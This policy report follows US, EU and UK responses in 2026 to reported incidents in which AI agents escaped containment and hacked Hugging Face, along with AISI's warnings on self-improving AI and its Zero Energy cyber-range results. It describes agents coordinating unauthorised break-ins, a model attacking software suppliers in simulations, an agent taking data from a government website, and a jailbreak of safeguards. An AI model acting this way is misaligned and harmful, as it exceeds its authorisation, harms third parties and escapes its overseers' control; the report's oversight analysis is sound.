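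Under the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), NIST could not agree to test a frontier model before release unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had contributed to building it. Officials could ask for:

- any measure the company already keeps of its use of AI in research
- an estimate of how much of that work AI did without human review
- the method behind the estimate

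Each evaluation would also have to test whether the model could do AI research by itself. The bill gives these jobs to the director of NIST, and its sponsors expect CAISI to carry them out. CAISI would use the results to follow trends across companies, which is difficult for outsiders because each company chooses what to count. CAISI could request measures like DeepMind's figure for fully delegated code changes.

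Participation would remain voluntary and the bill would create no new regulatory mandates, according to MeriTalk's summary of a press release from Harrigan's office. This makes the bill easier for companies to accept, but a developer that disliked the questions could decline to sign an agreement, and CAISI would then also lose the chance to test its model. The disclosure rule covers only NIST's agreements, so it apparently would not cover a review by the National Security Agency under Trump's June order. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as introduced, with no later progress.

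### Questions for the companies

Legislators also began asking the companies for information. Ogles (2026), the chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Altman on 31 July about the limits of safeguards and how to make test environments more secure. A week later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter asking how Meta monitored its models and who authorised weaker safeguards during tests. On 10 August, 18 members of Congress led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

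Casar had also asked OpenAI for the logs of its incidents. The company replied on 31 August by pointing to its own report and METR's, among other sources. Casar's office called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation in September 2026. His letter of the 9th gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over documents. He cited METR's account of how the agents had coordinated, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a legislator using an outside evaluator's findings. But he went beyond those findings when he accused OpenAI of knowing about the behaviour and letting the tests continue. METR had mainly examined one week in July and had not tried to establish what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's own timeline gives his accusation some support, because it shows that one of the company's teams had noticed unauthorised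 activity in May.

Hawley also complained that the investigators could not question the model responsible for most of the attack and that OpenAI had redacted important details. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised a related concern, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the review and limited the data to one week.

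The senators' questions came just after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of acting irresponsibly. OpenAI told the senators that the incident was a warning about increasingly capable AI and pointed to its published report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In mid-September, ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to House leaders asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. They objected to relying on companies' "self-selected public reporting" and noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack for about a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. But the House was about to recess until after the November elections, and its speaker cancelled the last day of votes.

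### A ban and the case against it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar wanted much stronger rules. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules. Sanders said the companies' own leaders admitted they did not fully understand the technology. Ro Khanna, another Democrat, announced a separate bill in September to ban self-improving AI.

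The superintelligence bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objected that this would criminalise AI that people already use. Such a law is hard to draft, and nobody has a test that shows exactly where the ban should begin. A ban limited to superintelligence may come too late, but one that covers earlier warning signs can catch useful products, especially when models gain new abilities every few months.

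In a social media post in mid-September, President Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax". His administration argued that burdensome rules could stifle innovation and help China overtake the United States (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*). The evidence from July does not support calling the risk a hoax, because the break-in was real. It does give sceptics some support, since the known harm was small and the worst behaviour occurred in tests with safeguards off. Trump's officials were monitoring the incident within two days of the disclosure (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Two weeks after his post, he signed the accord on companies' internal controls.

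The Institute for Progress favours cheap preparation, and its main example is how poorly the government had prepared for Mythos. The institute thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year, about 0.04% of the $205 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Skilled testers and better data would be useful even if AI progress slowed, so Congress could pay for them without first settling how dangerous the technology is. But preparation alone would not stop a company from building something unsafe, which is Sanders and Casar's main worry.

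### China and the midterm elections

American companies' fear of losing to China is a large part of the case against slowing down. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

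A government can use an incident channel only to share what it knows. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its models had done, and American law gave federal officials no reliable way to find out sooner. The reporting duties in the Great American AI Act could therefore make the channel more useful, even though little of the draft concerns China.

The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, which gives them more influence over which AI bills get hearings. Casar has said that banning recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be narrower than his bill with Sanders. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any bill it passes, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

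## August to December 2026: the European Union's legal powers

The European Union already has the kind of powers that Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information about the most capable AI models, test them itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Its authority comes from the AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. A finding in the EU can lead to an order that the developer must obey, unlike a finding by AISI or CAISI. As of early December 2026, however, the Commission had only asked questions.

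### From notification to a fine

The process starts when a developer gives notice, under Article 52 of the Act, that a model has passed the 10^25 threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission's outline of the rules. Systemic risks include large-scale harm from biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI acting outside human control. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's parameters, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the Act can also cover Chinese open-weight models.

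These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. To help companies comply, the EU published a code of practice in July 2025, drafted by independent experts under Article 56. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show they meet their legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed. Meta refused when the code came out, but it still has to obey the Act.

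Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. An alert requires a simple majority of the panel, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, and can lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. The Commission may decide not to act on an alert, and it can start an inquiry without one.

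The next step is usually a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents a developer must keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if a third of the panel's members (20 people) support it.

The AI Office can test the model under Article 92 if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A developer that refuses access can be fined, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

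*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled the details of the European Commission's powers two weeks before they began. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and parameters, access to the servers that run it, and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer does not learn the test questions. AISI and METR get such terms only if a developer agrees.

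The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company that does not comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

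Before imposing a fine, the Commission must open formal proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

### Who would do the testing

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff, but it has no rules to enforce. The AI Office also gets help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

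The Commission can also hire outside testers. It can choose them from a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. When judging whether testers are independent, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, though a recent contract does not automatically disqualify them. This requirement addresses the conflicts of interest that worry critics of company-funded reviews, but it could make hiring harder because many experienced evaluators have worked for the companies they would be testing.

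The European Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Member states had insisted on at least one expert each, and on reserving 80% of the seats for people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament, had worried in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas would fill the panel with generalists. Zenner wanted people with experience of testing frontier models from outside the companies that develop them.

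Despite the quotas, the members include prominent specialists such as Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Ten of the 60 come from outside the EU and the four neighbouring countries. Most members are academics, however, and they serve alongside their other work.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, updated on 5 November, mentions none, though it does mention a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and recursive self-improvement. The panel may have had some influence without using its formal power. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it sent questions to the developers.

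### Five months to get access to Mythos

The Commission sought access to Claude Mythos before it had any power to demand it. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the model, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission and the company had met four or five times, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports Regnier as saying that once the AI Office's powers started in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

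At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask again. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Give EU's Cybersecurity Agency Access To Mythos* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic told the Commission that weekend it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. On 1 June the Commission confirmed only that it had held productive meetings about possible future access (Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026)).

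This was only an offer, and months of argument followed over what ENISA could do with the model. The American export controls on Mythos 5 in June complicated the talks. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use (Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

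The new powers may have helped, since ENISA got access less than six weeks after they began and Regnier had openly threatened to use them. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" rather than a legal demand. The access also went to ENISA, which studies cyber threats, rather than to the AI Office, which enforces the Act.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

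On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

In late August the Commission sent its first formal questions to about 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 companies got them on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that she confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, because she thought good evaluations needed more expertise and time as models improved.

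Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitored the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers ran models in environments that the models could not escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

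On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the official position on 6 December.

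| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2026 | Questions on safety and copyright go to about 30 companies | Virkkunen has confirmed the questions and rough numbers |
| October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic get questions about the break-ins | The Commission confirms sending requests; details come from unnamed sources |
| 24 November 2026 | Both companies' replies arrive | The Commission confirms it has replies; the date comes from press reports |
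| December 2026 or January 2027 | Formal proceedings open | Unnamed sources describe a plan; the Commission has not confirmed it |

The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. It can send questions as a simple request or a formal decision, and it has not said which it used, so their legal force is unclear (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*).

The inquiry began with the companies' own disclosures, not with a test by the AI Office or an alert from the panel. The public alarm that followed made it hard for the Commission to do nothing. Politics could still slow the case. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings could worsen relations with Washington.

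### Does the Act cover tests of unreleased models?

Article 2(8) may give OpenAI and Anthropic a defence, because it exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. Some legal experts think this defence is conclusive because the break-ins happened during tests. It seems strongest for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The exemption is also sensible, because researchers could hardly develop a model if they had to meet every duty before they knew what it could do.

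A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act's text gives this argument some support, because the testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such tests as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental break-in well. The official's reading would also mean that a developer had no duty to contain a model until containment had failed.

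Bloomberg's sources argue more convincingly that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. On this view, a company that already sells a model with systemic risk in Europe cannot ignore what that model might do in the company's laboratory.

The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, than over the research model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, two days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and the exemption is hard to apply to a model already on the market. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards.

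The companies might also object to a fine for what they did before August. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, when the duties were in force but the Commission could not yet enforce them. European courts have not ruled on whether such fines are allowed.

If the companies win, the Commission will have little power over models before their release. That would leave a large gap in the Act, because developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them.

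### Comparison with the voluntary systems

The voluntary systems have been much faster. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement, while ENISA waited five months for access to any version. The Commission received the latest replies four and a half months after the Hugging Face break-in. Some of this delay comes from the right to reply and other legal protections, which matter more when a finding can lead to a large fine. The Commission was also new to this work. Its emergency power could make it quicker in a crisis.

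The EU has stronger rights of access to models but less experience of testing them. No British or American evaluator can legally demand a model's parameters, but AISI has spent nearly three years testing unreleased models with developers' consent. The Commission's rights would matter most if a company refused to cooperate. They may be of little use if a developer keeps a model out of Europe.

The EU's main advantage is that a bad evaluation result can lead to a binding order, though the Commission has so far ordered no changes to any frontier model. Companies sometimes act quickly on non-binding advice, as OpenAI did over ChatGPT Agent. The US government can act forcefully without the AI Act's procedures, as it did over Claude Fable 5, whereas the Commission would have to give its reasons, show the company the evidence and consider its reply before fining it.

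### Are companies less open, or slower to release?

Legal duties could lead companies that fear a fine to tell officials less. Under the implementing regulation, a company that volunteers documents for use in formal proceedings also accepts that the Commission may show them to the company under investigation, with protections for business secrets. A developer might therefore hesitate to share what it knows about a rival or a shared contractor.

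The evidence from the summer points the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins before they told the public, even though the Commission would gain the power to fine them within days. This is a weak test of their openness, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its systems and OpenAI was about to disclose its own role. The AI Office later found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, which could mean that the companies had become more guarded. But both have also withheld information when no fine was at stake. OpenAI kept its logs from Congress, and Anthropic redacted METR's report.

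Companies might also release models later in Europe, or not at all. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its dispute with regulators was mainly about data protection. There is little public evidence that the AI Act's safety duties have delayed a frontier model. ENISA's long wait for Mythos had other causes, including Anthropic's limits on who could use the model and the American export controls. AISI reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 either, though Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act.

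## September to December 2026: the British institute warns the prime minister

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only one government body outside the United States, the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A few months later the institute got no access to a successor, Mythos 5.1. By the end of November AISI's directors were advising Prime Minister Andy Burnham on how close AI had come to improving itself, and he was quoting them to Parliament. Their advice drew on tests that any developer could refuse to allow, sometimes because the American government had asked it to.

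### Losing access and getting it back

AISI said in a September letter that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States. *Build machines that serve us*, in The Tribune, summarises a Politico report that may explain why. Two anonymous sources, one of them a senior American official, told Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In May, some in the industry had already asked whether a company that gave a model to the US government could still share it with allied countries.

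Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safe, but he did not address access to the model.

AISI still had access to some models. The Cabinet Office said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, before its public release. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including some at the United Nations in New York and some at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had brought together leading AI companies.

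The minister acknowledged that the arrangement might not last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said, though he was confident that AISI would be able to test the newest models (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

If Politico's report is right, AISI needs the American government's consent as well as the developer's. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would do little about a model that an American company does not sell there. It also could not override American export controls, which for a time in June covered evaluators from friendly countries. Despite the AI Act, the EU's cybersecurity agency still could not use Mythos 5.1 in September.

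Consent also limits what evaluators can do with a model they receive. In April AISI's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. OpenAI said its own tests confirmed that it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe, and that no developer should decide alone whether a model is safe to release.

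There is little sign that AISI's dependence on companies for access has made it hesitate to publish bad news about them. On 28 September, while the government was still negotiating over access, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *Updates on AISI's work* lists the finding alongside the institute's follow-up studies of the incident in its own tests that summer.

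### The letter of 29 November

In their letter to Burnham, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. Their main claim was about recursive self-improvement. They wrote that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI doing this without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted by The Straits Times.

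The Russian business site Incrussia gives the figures behind the claim. In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research work, but Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed without people.

The average OpenAI researcher was managing almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice what the company paid its researchers, not counting their shares.

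These figures measure activity, not progress. Six days of agents' work may produce much less than six days of a good researcher's work, and some of it may be useless. But the figures show why supervision is getting harder. A researcher who spent all day checking six days of agents' work would have ten minutes for each hour of it.

De Zoete and Burnikell were therefore worried about partial as well as full automation. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models, including the ones that do the checking. AISI had been studying this problem since at least May, when it published a report on how people could become less able to oversee AI.

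The directors wrote that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, they also told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend.

They also warned that governments might find out too late. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays Politico's account, adds that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. An institute that mainly tests models shortly before their release would have trouble seeing it start.

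De Zoete and Burnikell said they remained "highly uncertain" whether AI would outpace people's ability to control it. They thought automation could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but did not know when this would happen or how large the effect would be. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They acknowledged that many of their figures came from developers' own estimates.

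That last weakness is serious, because AISI can't easily check how Anthropic counts its research tasks. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in AI research, which also suggests that heavy use of AI does not always mean faster progress. But a company has less reason to exaggerate to a government institute than to investors, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures both rose steeply. These figures are good evidence that AI is doing much more of the work at the two companies, but weaker evidence that it will soon do that work without people.

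AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards for companies within weeks. They would cover monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research, and managing risk. Developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits.

### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees and questions the prime minister a few times a year. He read out AISI's central judgement, including the words "though remain highly uncertain". This was more cautious than a minister's statement to the House of Lords in January, which described growth as "almost certain".

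Burnham said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, but that it was not "all doom" and he did not want to be alarmist. 10 Downing Street's press release the next day, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, was a little less careful. It left out AISI's statement of uncertainty and described progress as much faster than anyone had expected. But Burnham had asked AISI to publish its letter, so readers could see what the institute's directors had written.

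Burnham's main proposal was international. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four aims:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
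- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Two of these aims respond closely to AISI's letter. Openness would help with the delay before governments learn about internal models, and independent checks would help with the safety limits that outsiders cannot verify. The first aim is much harder to achieve. If no known method ensures that a model does what its developers intend, a government can endorse the aim but cannot yet guarantee it.

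Burnham told the committee that waiting for the G20 leaders' summit in Britain in November 2027 would be too late. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow more than fivefold between his speech and the summit. AISI was therefore due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's help to other countries, and King Charles planned to host a session on principles for AI on 4 December.

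At home, Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it himself. This gives AISI's findings a regular route to senior ministers, who control budgets and propose laws.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December, the day after Burnham's appearance, AISI published the results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's defences.

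AISI's earlier ranges had a route to the target that their designers had planted. In Zero Energy, AISI set up stronger defences and planted no route. It told the models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and gave them no hints.

| Model | Completed runs in which the model succeeded | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
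| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |

Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the times and costs. Some news reports said GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about five hours, but that was its fastest run, which cost about $50. A typical run took three times as long.

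Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that a model always succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of succeeding in all 12 runs is p^12. This falls to 5% when

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

A model with a success rate below about 78% would therefore be unlikely to produce this result. The result is still much stronger than Mythos Preview's in April, when that model completed an easier range in three of ten runs.

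The institute had not expected any public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer," de Zoete told The Guardian, as quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts of cyber capability all year, but progress still exceeded them. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

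### How far the result applies to real networks

AISI misconfigured the range, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended, although they still had no login details. In effect, the models started partway in, so the result shows little about whether they could break in from outside. AISI plans to fix the error and test both starting positions separately.

The error is unlikely to explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it probably began with the same advantage. If so, something else must explain the difference between it and the newer models.

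Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates issued since September. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on.

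Having no internet access held the models back, and AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could also improve their results. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is a reasonable description of what the models can do under similar conditions, but they might do worse against a network with people defending it.

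Diario TI dates AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November. OpenAI already rated both Astra models "critical" for cyber risk under its own safety framework. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, within days of the test, relying on safeguards to block misuse. There is no public sign that AISI's result delayed the release, and the government had no power to require a delay, only to ask for one.

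### Advice to organisations and repairs in government

The NCSC responded the day AISI published the result. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up and told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He stressed the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help, given the security weaknesses his agency often sees.

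Haigh expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggested that such models trail the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so a gap of that length would end between January and March 2027. The gap could be longer this time, but an organisation that reviews its risks once a year may still not have time for another review before it closes.

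Most of his advice was familiar. Organisations should remove systems from the internet if they don't need to be there, watch the rest continuously, keep tested backups and protect administrators' accounts. They should install security fixes within hours instead of days. They should take old systems offline if they cannot repair or monitor them, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in.

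The government would struggle to follow this advice itself. In his October speech, Narayan said a central monitoring service had cut the time departments took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Eight days is still far slower than Haigh's standard for systems exposed to the internet. Narayan planned to use AI to look for weaknesses in government systems before attackers found them. In two pilots, frontier models had helped staff find and deal with more than a thousand weaknesses.

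He also promised procedures for incidents caused by AI agents, covering how to contain an agent and how to support people it had harmed. His example was an OpenAI agent that had obtained information from an Australian government website without authorisation. The procedures would help officials respond once they knew about an incident, but developers would still have no duty to report one.

### What else moved the government

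AISI's influence on Burnham is easier to trace than in most such cases, because he received its letter before he spoke, quoted it accurately and told the committee where the words came from. But he was also responding to other events, which explain some of his measures better than the letter does.

The clearest example is the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which had disrupted its systems and payments a week earlier. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI, though investigators had not finished. He ordered an urgent investigation, a review of lessons for the rest of government and a rapid check of every department's defences. He would very probably have taken these steps without AISI's letter. The NCSC had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

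Before the letter, the Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. Downing Street did not say how much of this would go to AISI. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December, too soon after the letter for officials to have written it in response.

Political pressure had been building since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. In a post, his former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded by calling for a new international treaty on superintelligence. So an international agreement was already being discussed in British politics well before AISI wrote to Burnham. Narayan had also joined the Cabinet before Hubinger's post.

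The letter explains Burnham's emphasis on self-improvement better than any of this does. An attack on a benefits system is evidence that criminals or hostile states can use AI, but it isn't evidence about whether AI can build its own successor. AISI's directors made the argument about self-improvement to him directly, with figures, and he repeated it.

Burnham had also discussed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, which makes it harder to separate AISI's influence from the companies'. Some of the most striking figures in the letter, dated the day after those conversations, came from Anthropic. The apparent agreement between AISI and the companies may therefore have come partly from Anthropic's evidence reaching him both directly and through the letter. AISI still added a judgement that the company heads could not, from people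 with no AI product to sell and three years of their own test results.

Zero Energy's part in the decision is unclear. The public learned of the result after Burnham's statement, but AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra more than two weeks before the institute's directors wrote to Burnham. De Zoete must have known the result by then. It is not publicly known whether he told Burnham.

### Which measures bind developers

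None of the British measures announced in autumn 2026 requires a developer to test a frontier model, share it with AISI or report what the model does during a test.

| Measure | Who has to act | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's access to models | Developers | None | Continuing by agreement |
| AISI's standards for developers | Developers | None | Drafts promised within weeks |
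| NCSC advice on Zero Energy | Any organisation | None | Published 1 December |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Probably political only | Proposed for 2027 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | Binding once passed | Government has promised to pass it |
| Amendment to the bill | Government | A commitment to hold a review | Government plans to propose it |
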